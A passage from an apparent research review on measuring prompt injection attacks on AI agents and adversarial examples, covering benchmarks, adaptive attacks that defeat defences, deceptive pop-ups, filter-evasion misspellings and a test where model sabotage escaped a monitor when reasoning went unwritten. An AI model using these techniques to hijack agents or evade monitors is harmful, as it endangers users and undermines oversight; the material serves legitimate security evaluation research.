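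Few harms are entirely permanent, though, and a user who finds out quickly can prevent some of the later damage even if she can't undo the original action. If her agent has leaked a password, she can change it before anyone logs in. A bank may be able to stop a payment that it hears about within the hour.

Discovery can also stop the attack from happening again. If a user has the same chance d of noticing each successful attack, and blocks the source as soon as she notices one, the expected number of successes is 1/d. Concealment that lowers her chance of noticing from 50 percent to 5 percent therefore raises the average from two successes to twenty. If each success leaks another customer's records, the total harm is ten times as large, even though no single leak can be undone. In practice the chances aren't independent, since someone who overlooks a line in today's summary will probably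 overlook it tomorrow. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers risk detection each time they try again.

This reply is weaker when an attacker reaches many people at once. Anthropic notes that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of noticing, at least one almost certainly will. An email provider that hears about the attack can remove the copies that agents haven't read. But if the agents summarise the inboxes overnight, they may have acted on all thousand copies before anyone wakes up.

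Preventing a repeat of an attack also requires finding its cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) studied an attack that plants a false company policy in the memory that several agents share. The policy affected the agents' work across 20 sessions, and standard tools could not identify the source even after the researchers had confirmed the harm. A company in that position might blame the model and replace it, leaving the false policy in memory for the next model to read.

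## The case for scoring only what the agent does

Researchers who use human ratings or measures of concealment assume that a person reads the payload or the agent's report, but often the agent is the only reader. If the choir secretary's agent clears her inbox at six in the morning, it acts on the garden newsletter before she wakes up, so whether the newsletter would have looked odd to her has no effect on the hall booking. On this view, researchers should score what the agent does and ignore how the payload looks.

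Let s be the chance that the agent obeys a payload it reads, and r the chance that a person removes the payload first. Then

chance that the attack works = (1 − r) × s

In the invented figures for the choir, the blunt newsletter worked 12 times out of 20 and the polite email 3 times out of 20. If nobody looks, r is zero for both, and the newsletter is four times as dangerous. If the secretary reads her mail first and never suspects the polite email, the newsletter is still more dangerous as long as she deletes it less than 75 percent of the time. At 75 percent, its success rate falls to (1 − 0.75) × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as the email's.

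A human standard does the most damage when researchers use it to decide which attacks to test. A developer who tests only the polite email will report a success rate of 15 percent for an agent that a stranger can hijack 60 percent of the time. Removing payloads from a test can only weaken the strongest attack in it or leave that attack unchanged, and attackers can still use the payloads the panel rejected.

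### Which attackers have to look innocent

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a similar argument about image classifiers and other machine-learning systems. They defined an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a harmless original. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who starts from a random item and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face this restriction, and sorted attacks by what limits the attacker.

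| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given item, altered so that no person can detect the change | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given item, altered visibly but with its content intact | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Fooling a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
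| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People matter in different ways in several of these cases. The boxing fans are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture to see the match for free. The guards could stop the intruder, so the disguise has to look like a real face. If nobody is watching the camera, the same intrusion becomes an unconstrained attack.

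The researchers looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a compelling one. Even the standard example in the field, a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, didn't qualify, because an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. They accept that subtlety often helps, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an obvious attack may still succeed when the attacker can't manage a subtle one.

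They also showed that a rule allowing only small changes can make a defence look stronger than it is. Nobody had broken the leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits under the usual limit on how much each pixel may change. When they ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This attack needed no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

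Gilmer and colleagues therefore want security researchers to state an explicit threat model, including who moves first and whether the contest repeats, and to motivate it with at least one real system. Under their scheme, the garden newsletter is an unconstrained attack if only the agent reads the inbox, but it has to be non-suspicious if the secretary reads her mail first.

### Getting text past a filter

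*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to text. Many researchers had carried over the rule from images that an altered message must stay close to the original. But someone who wants to post abuse past a moderation filter only needs the filter to let the message through and readers to understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore gave top priority to fooling the filter, preserving the meaning and needing few tries, and ranked small changes and good grammar second.

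The ROCKET attack imitates what ordinary users do to get past filters. It inserts spaces inside words, swaps or deletes letters, and appends distracting words such as "peace". In its developers' tests on a set of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4 percent of the time and needed an average of 18.5 queries to the filter. An established method that replaces words with synonyms succeeded 9.9 percent of the time and needed an average of 107 queries. Human annotators also rated whether the altered messages kept their meaning, with a maximum score of 2. On toxic text, ROCKET scored 1.98 and the synonym method scored 0.94.

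The crude attack didn't always do best. On satirical news, it succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for a method that uses a language model to pick replacement words. Chen and colleagues tested only one classifier. They also point out that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and they object to putting polish first only when it conflicts with the attacker's main aims.

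The argument is stronger for agents than for filters, because a payload for an agent only has to produce an action, which a program can check for. An abusive message has to get past the filter and reach a human reader with its meaning intact, so a person still has to judge whether the attack worked.

### How AgentDojo and WASP count success

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark on this principle. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency) and fills them with invented emails, calendars and accounts. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 goals, which gave 629 test cases:

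(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

After each AgentDojo run, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the simulated environment, for example whether money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a payload good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo, which now has over 900 combinations, also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request. This helps researchers tell whether an agent resisted an attack or couldn't have carried out the goal anyway.

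AgentDojo counts an attack as successful even if the user would notice it. In one travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, which a user who had asked for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London would quickly spot. The benchmark also reports how often the agent completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects. This measures the agent's robustness, whereas MobileProbe's stealth figure counts tasks completed alongside a successful attack.

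WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues that plants comments on copies of GitLab and Reddit, doesn't require concealment either. Its 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and posting a comment that calls another member a liar. The user would surely notice the deletion, but WASP still counts it as a full success, which seems right if there is no backup.

### Attackers who adapt

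A benchmark with fixed payloads can overstate an agent's safety, even if it ignores how plausible the attacks look. Developers can tune a defence until it blocks every payload on the list, but an attacker will then write a new one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence by trying some payloads, scoring the results, and using the best ones to write the next batch.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some were defences against prompt injection, and others were against users who try to get forbidden answers. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

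One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Another, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but an automated search for better payloads raised this to over 95 percent for both. People in a competition with more than 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed the use of a lot of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could fail, not how much effort it would take to break them. A company therefore can't use the 95 percent figure to estimate how many attackers would make that effort.

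An attacker can succeed more often by choosing among existing payloads than by using the same one every time. If three payloads each work in 10 of 100 test cases, and no two work in the same case, an attacker who picks the right payload for each case succeeds in 30. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report this combined figure, which counts an attack as successful if any payload in a collection works.

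Adaptive testing also addresses part of the case for realism. Chang and colleagues found that payloads rewritten to fit the user's task got past a model that had resisted all the originals. But an attacker who is free to send anything can also send plausible payloads, so a thorough search for whatever works should find them too. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a system seems safer against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, and they treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. If plausible payloads beat an unrestricted set, the unrestricted set was missing some of the best attacks.

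One payload that worked against sandwiching is written as an access policy under which the user must complete a one-time credential check, which includes inviting a stranger to the company's Slack. It reads like office procedure, and the search found it by looking for payloads that worked. Still, no search can cover everything, so what looks plausible may be a good guide to where to look first.

### Pop-ups that people would close

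Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran the clearest early test of undisguised attacks in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. They argued that it isn't essential whether people can see or recognise an attack if the agent works with little or no supervision. So they used on-screen pop-ups that they expected an experienced user to recognise and ignore. A typical pop-up showed a short version of the user's own request in capitals, an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and a button marked "OK".

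The team tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy website tasks. On average, the agents clicked on the pop-ups 86 percent of the time. That figure counts steps, not tasks, so an agent could add to it more than once during a single task. The clicks did nothing, but on the desktop they wasted so many steps that no agent finished more than 10 percent of its tasks.

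The wording of the pop-up greatly affected how often the agent clicked it. The table gives the share of steps on which it did so. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on websites.

| Headline on the pop-up | Desktop, image only | Desktop, image and text labels | Websites, image and text labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| "VIRUS DETECTED" | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
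| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

The fake virus alert is a trick that scammers use on people. It worked on agents that saw only an image of the screen but hardly ever on the website agent, which also received the alert as text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text explains the difference. A panel rating the alert could not predict this difference, because people see the same alert in each case.

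These models are now two years old, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. Jin and colleagues' fake dialog boxes fooled phone agents about nine times out of ten, though the team had up to fifteen tries at each task and made the boxes look genuine. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5. We can't tell from either result how a current agent would respond to Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups.

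### What the laboratories publish

AI companies release most major models with a system card that describes how they tested the model. The prompt injection figures in these cards are mostly attack success rates, but the tests behind them vary widely. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to a user's other services. The card gave a robustness score, where higher is better.

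OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update to the model's card. Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. GPT-Red, another OpenAI model, generated these attacks automatically. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. TechRepublic cautions that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

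An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which system is scored. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. A company that builds its own agent on the model may not have the same safeguards, so the higher figure could be more relevant to it.

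The card for Claude Fable 5 reports attacks on coding agents by adaptive attackers who had 200 attempts at each scenario. The attackers succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card. The card also covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reports had the best result up to that point on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark.

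None of these prompt injection figures measures whether a person would have noticed the payload or the agent's action. The Fable 5 card does measure detection, but in a different test, where the model itself tries to sabotage a task and an automated monitor tries to catch it. Digital Applied reports that no sabotage escaped a monitor that could read the model's written reasoning, and that 9.2 percent escaped when the model stopped writing its reasoning down.

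One practical reason to leave people out of these scores is that a laboratory doesn't know who will supervise its model. Anthropic has told users of one of its agents to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". VentureBeat quotes Willison's reply that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. If he is right, a low score that depended on users noticing attacks would understate the risk to many of the product's users.

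### What the attacker can reach

The main objection to scoring only the agent's behaviour is that a success rate can include attacks nobody could carry out. Zhang and colleagues' 86 percent success rate is for an attacker who knows what the user asked for. They point out that an attacker can buy advertising space or email a clickable image, but neither would reveal the user's request. Evtimov and colleagues also object to tests that count harmless results as successes, such as getting an agent to print "I have been pwned".

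We can fix this by limiting what the attacker knows and controls. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the image-only desktop agent's click rate fell from 93.3 to 53.9 percent, and the website agent's fell from 62.1 to 8 percent. These lower figures are much better estimates of what an advertiser could do, and no one had to rate the pop-ups to get them. WASP similarly includes two versions of its payloads, one for an attacker who knows the user's request and one for an attacker who doesn't.

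How much an attacker gains from knowing about the victim or the system depends on the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that details such as the user's name helped their attacks only marginally. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of each limit on the attacker and can't assume that a realistic attacker is always weak.

A limit on appearance would be a poor substitute, since it would exclude the shouted comments on GitLab and allow the altered product photo.

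Sometimes, though, a rule about appearance does limit what the attacker can do. An advertising network may require every advertisement to carry a label. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the "OK" on the button with "ADVERTISEMENT", and clicks by the image-only desktop agent fell to 66.5 percent. The label belongs in the threat model because the network can reject advertisements without it. A secretary who reads every message before her agent sees it also belongs there, because she can delete messages, and the number to put in the formula is how often she would actually delete the newsletter.

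## Why pixel distance does not measure what people see

Judging attacks by how they look requires a way to measure how they look. Researchers who attacked image classifiers rarely asked people what they could see. Instead, they used a formula that combines the changes to all the pixels into one number, and they counted an attack only if that number was small. Other researchers later compared the formula with what people notice and found a poor match.

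### Where the small-change requirement came from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based the requirement on what a digital image can record. These images often store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and discard anything finer, so a change of less than one step shouldn't affect a classifier's answer. They changed each value in a photograph of a panda by about one step. People can't see the difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer.

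They also explained why such tiny changes can work. A simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who changes each of n values by ε, in the direction that helps the attack, shifts the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the total can change a lot even when each value changes very little.

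The same researchers allowed much larger changes to handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the full range, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them afterwards. This limit depended on human readers, but nobody had measured what they noticed.

A small limit on pixel distance also saved researchers from having to ask people what each altered image showed. If an altered photo of a panda must stay close to the original, researchers can assume it still shows a panda, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called these distance formulas convenient but showed that, under three common ones, a different digit can be closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) used the most popular formula because "visually indistinguishable"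 is hard to define rigorously, but acknowledged that such formulas don't measure perceived similarity adequately.

### What the formula leaves out

These formulas are called p-norms. If x₀ is the original image and x the altered one, each a list of d colour values, then

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (|x₁ − x₀,₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − x₀,d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the sum of the changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Higher values of p give more weight to the biggest changes. Researchers also use the ∞-norm, which is the largest change, and the 0-norm, which is the number of values changed.

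Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows a gravel path under a clear sky. One attacker brightens 100 pixels scattered over the gravel by 50 steps each. Another brightens each pixel in a 10 by 10 block of sky by 50 steps. Both changes have a 0-norm of 100, a 1-norm of 5,000, a 2-norm of √(100 × 50²) = 500 and an ∞-norm of 50. Few people would notice the changed pixels in the gravel, but the square in the sky would be easy to see. Every p-norm is the same for both changes because the formula doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are.

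Two pictures can also look the same to a person when their pixel distance is large. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by 255, the largest distance possible, but a person would see the same stripes. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight rotations and shifts of ordinary pictures.

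### Letting people find the smallest visible change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the formula in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. If some p-norm matches human vision, all just-noticeable versions of a picture should be the same distance from the original, whatever kind of change produced them. The researchers could let people find just-noticeable versions in several ways and check whether the distances agreed, without knowing the distance in advance.

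The study used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and distorted each in ten ways. Two of the distortions came from standard attack algorithms, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. The other eight changed a set of values by equal amounts. The set could be a single red value, 288 values either scattered or grouped together, a large central square, or the whole picture.

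Participants pressed a key to strengthen the distortion step by step and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They could go back a step. The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept the 42 people who submitted within two steps of that point in all four checks.

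The table compares pairs of distortions at the median point where people noticed them. If the norm in a row matched perception, the two distances in that row would be about equal.

| Picture and norm | One distortion | Another distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, 1-norm | FGSM attack: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours: 8,928 |
| Macaw, 2-norm | PGD attack: about 1,049 | Whole picture: about 4,402 |
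| Cat, ∞-norm | Central 8 by 12 rectangle: 35 | Central 101 by 101 square: 12 |

For the panda image, the first distance is about 120 times the second. The 0-norm, which counts how many values changed, also fails, because people noticed a fixed set of changed values only when the changes were strong enough.

Another comparison, like the one between the gravel and the sky, ruled out every remaining p. Two distortions each changed 288 red values in the cat picture, so at equal strength their distances from the original were equal for every p. People noticed the change at a median strength of 37 when the values were around the cat's eyes and 62 when they were scattered. The researchers had expected this, since people presumably look at the eyes.

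Colour and edges also affected what people noticed. On the panda, people needed a strength of 57.5 to notice changes to 288 red values in 288 pixels, but only 31 when the same number of values covered all three colours in 96 pixels. They noticed a change to the panda's central square at a strength of 6, but needed 9.5 when the whole picture changed, even though that altered over 237,000 more values. The researchers suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

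Sen and colleagues then tried three other kinds of measure, including structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. None gave a constant distance for pictures whose changes were just noticeable. The 3-norm varied least of all the measures they tested, but it still varied considerably.

They also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms in their attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception well, half used p-norms because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. Research on these norms continues, for example in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

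The experiment's main limit is that participants could compare the altered picture with the original and knew to expect a change. Someone who sees only the altered picture might miss much larger changes. The p-norm would probably still be a poor measure of what people notice, because removing the original would make some distortions harder to spot than others. A bright square on a panda looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the original photograph, but a slight brightening of the whole picture may not.

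### Small distances that change what a picture shows

An alteration can also stay within the usual limit on pixel distance and still make people see something else in the picture. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people what small images showed. Some saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary attacks on a classifier, and others saw images altered by similar amounts but designed to mislead people as well. The table shows how often each group answered correctly.

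| Images and norm | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0-norm | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs, 2-norm | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs, ∞-norm | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited the images by hand and changed about 4.5 percent of the pixels on average, compared with about 4.9 percent for ordinary attacks. For the photographs, the team steered an attack algorithm towards images with low structural similarity to the original.

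Sharif and colleagues argue that the limits on pixel distance in earlier attacks allowed images that would look wrong to people, though they don't claim that the attacks produced such images. A stricter limit might rule these images out, but it might also exclude attacks that work. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, and asking people to name an object is a coarser test than asking whether they notice a change.

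This matters for defences because developers often train a classifier to give the same answer for every image within the limit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes small changes to images of digits that make people read a different digit while the classifier keeps its original answer. Classifiers that better resisted the usual attacks agreed with people less often on these images, because they had learned to ignore changes that matter to people.

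### When a norm does fairly well

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, built a database to find a replacement for p-norms. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs to make 360 altered pictures. In a laboratory, 18 people compared each altered picture with its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

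Fezza and colleagues then compared the viewers' ranking of the pictures with the rankings given by 15 image-quality measures and three norms. The ∞-norm did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.645 (1 would be perfect agreement). The best measure, which models how people detect distortions, reached 0.973. They concluded that p-norms are unsuitable and that the image-quality measures are a solid alternative.

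Their own figures are more favorable to the 2-norm, which scored 0.958, above the 0.939 for structural similarity. Peak signal-to-noise ratio also scored exactly 0.958, because for pictures of the same size it is the 2-norm on a logarithmic scale. It contains no model of human vision, yet it scored higher on ordinary linear correlation than all but one of the other measures.

This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues' results because the two teams varied different things. Fezza and colleagues' six attacks all follow the classifier's gradients and tend to spread noise across the picture, so the altered pictures differed mostly in how much noise they contained, from none that anyone could see to a great deal. Sen and colleagues deliberately varied the location and shape of the changes. A norm is probably adequate for separating a little noise from a lot of similar noise, but it is a poor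 guide when the attacker can choose where to put the changes.

### Measures that use a neural network

Defenders of automatic measurement can reply that researchers just need a better formula. One candidate is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and records the network's internal activity at each layer. After scaling the activity so that no layer dominates because of its size, it takes the 2-norm of the difference:

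distance = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖₂

where φ is the list of scaled activities. Two pictures can differ in thousands of pixels and still be close by this measure, provided the network responds to them in similar ways.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared LPIPS with human detection. Participants saw a picture for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture, then said whether the two pictures were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people said the pictures differed.

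A measure that works on ordinary attacks may still fail when an attacker optimises against it, because a search within the measure's limit may find pictures that it wrongly scores as similar. Laidlaw and colleagues partly tested this with two of their seven attacks, which searched for the most damaging picture within an LPIPS limit. One of these cut the accuracy of their most resistant classifier to 2.4 percent on a set of everyday photographs. LPIPS still tracked human detection with both attacks included.

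That is encouraging, but both attacks were designed to find pictures that fool a classifier. Searching for pictures that look altered to people despite a low LPIPS distance would be a harder test of the measure, and neither attack did this. The figure of 0.94 is also based on averages for whole groups of pictures, so it could hide large errors on individual ones.

Sen and colleagues had found a problem with a cruder network-based measure, which used only the last hidden layer of the network under attack. On the macaw, people noticed scattered red dots at a median distance of 1.8, but noticed a PGD attack at a median of 13.6. The attack is designed to disturb the network, so it isn't surprising that the network's activity changed a lot before people saw anything.

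### Pictures with no pixel limit

Some newer attacks drop the pixel limit and recolour or redraw parts of the picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people chose between altered and original pictures, so a score of 50 percent would mean they had no preference. When the changes were large, they preferred the altered picture 43.7 percent of the time if the attack had recoloured it, but only 33.2 percent if it had added ordinary noise.

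*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested that recolouring attack, cAdv, and five others on 346 people. Each person rated 50 genuine and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without the originals for comparison. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the pictures. The last column shows how often each attack fooled the image classifier it targeted.

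| Attack | People's rating, genuine | People's rating, altered | GPT-4o's rating, altered | Fooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 8.1% |
| SemanticAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 14.2% |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 42.8% |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 92.2% |

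An attack counted as imperceptible only if its altered pictures scored within 0.2 of the genuine ones, and no attack came close. The most obvious attack worked best, and the least obvious worked worst.

The result for cAdv is much worse than it was in 2019. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist small changes, which may have forced the attack to recolour more heavily. Their participants had also just passed a test in spotting altered pictures, so they were probably more alert than people who see a picture by chance.

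Automatic measures did badly. The researchers combined eight of them into one ranking, which was almost the reverse of the human one and put Natural Color Fool first. Most of the eight used features from a neural network. In a separate analysis of 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original, even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. That is far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS, though they tested different attacks and compared averages.

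Researchers can also use people's judgments instead of a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), people guided the attack. An algorithm produced a small batch of altered images, asked a participant to pick those that looked most like the original, and used the choices to make the next batch. About ten such questions were enough to find an image that the classifier got wrong. The method works because people are better at picking the closest of several images than at putting a number on the difference.

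### Text has no invisible change

When researchers began attacking text classifiers, they borrowed the idea of a small change from attacks on images. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that this idea doesn't carry over to text, because two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The paper proposes four requirements that an attack might have to meet, depending on its purpose: keeping the meaning, keeping the grammar, keeping most of the characters, and not looking suspicious. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line but would make a reader suspicious.

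One study examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The attacks were supposed to preserve meaning and used automatic checks for this. TextFooler, for example, converted words and sentences into lists of numbers and required the lists to be similar before and after each change. The results included "Gargantuan character interaction" in place of "Great character interaction".

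Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, another attack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's altered texts had more errors than their originals. The researchers then used human judgments to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler and added a grammar check. The altered texts became less noticeable and kept their meaning better, but TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

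So the automatic check was not useless. Its threshold had been far too lenient, and nobody could have known this without asking people.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews. Participants judged 60.3 percent of the altered texts to be computer-altered and identified 52.38 percent of the changed words. They also disagreed with the original positive or negative label on 28.14 percent of the altered texts. But they disagreed with it on about 11 percent of unaltered reviews too, so the attacks account for perhaps 17 points of the disagreement. Results varied widely between attacks, with participants giving the expected label to 87.5 percent of the texts from one attack and 55.4 percent from two others.

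Word-swap attacks may read awkwardly because swapping words one at a time is a poor way to write a convincing message, not because algorithms choose the words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when people had to fool a classifier by swapping words under similar constraints, their texts were about as natural and grammatical as the machines'. An attacker who writes an email to an agent from scratch doesn't have this problem.

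Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that existing attacks are impractical where humans are involved. That is reasonable for a phishing email, which has to convince its reader, but too broad as a general rule. Chen and colleagues, for example, got misspelled abuse past a filter with the meaning of the abuse intact.

### A bad measure of something that may still matter

None of these studies shows that human perception is irrelevant to security. Sen and colleagues assume that a person inspects pictures before the classifier receives them. The p-norm's mismatch with human perception matters only if that person exists. In that case, an attacker who relies on the p-norm may send an altered picture that the inspector catches immediately, and a defender may overlook one that the inspector would miss.

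Borji argues that p-norms don't measure perceived similarity. He also argues that requiring imperceptible changes makes little sense when a system handles too many images for people to check. The second argument depends on whether anyone is looking, which experiments on eyesight can't determine, so someone could accept the first argument and reject the second.

### Automatic scores for what agents read

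Researchers who test agents may be tempted to replace human ratings of realism with a score that a computer can produce. One option is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each of N words a probability pᵢ based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

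Perplexity is an average, so a long text can have a low score even if it contains a strange passage. Suppose the garden newsletter that the choir secretary receives has 480 ordinary words with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-word instruction addressed to email assistants with a perplexity of 60. The perplexity of the whole message is 20 × 3^(20/500), or about 20.9. People would still notice the instruction because it stands out, like the pixels in the sky.

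Scoring each sentence separately would help with this, but perplexity could still differ from what a person finds strange. An order to mark a message as read is plain English, and a language model may assign each word a fairly high probability. The secretary would still find the order strange because garden shops don't give instructions about her inbox. A genuine delivery notice with a long tracking number may have high perplexity but seem ordinary to her. Perplexity should do better at catching the strings of gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

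The other option is to ask a language model, which can at least consider the context, how natural a payload looks. The best evidence on this comes from SCOOTER, although it concerns pictures. GPT-4o ranked the six attacks in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, whereas the combined automatic measures nearly reversed the order. GPT-4o did worse on individual pictures. It gave a negative rating to 89 to 95 percent of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 61 percent of those from ACA and 29 percent of those from AdvPP. It was therefore least reliable on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot and where careful judgment mattered most.

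GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better. But with any model as judge, an attacker, or a researcher simulating one, can keep revising a payload until the judge approves it. The revisions may make the payload more natural or only exploit the judge's mistakes, and the score doesn't show which.

The human ratings in MobileProbe can't show how well its two model judges agreed with people, because the raters saw only payloads that the judges had accepted. A fair comparison would have people and models rate the same mixture of accepted payloads, rejected payloads and genuine messages.

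Checking a model's ratings against people's needn't cost much. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o rate nearly 3,000 pictures would cost about $4.90, while a full human study of one attack costs about $293. A team could have a model rate every payload and pay people to rate a sample, including some payloads that the model had approved after many revisions. If people and the model disagreed mainly on those, the team would know that its search had been exploiting errors in the model's ratings.

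## What people notice in phishing messages and pages

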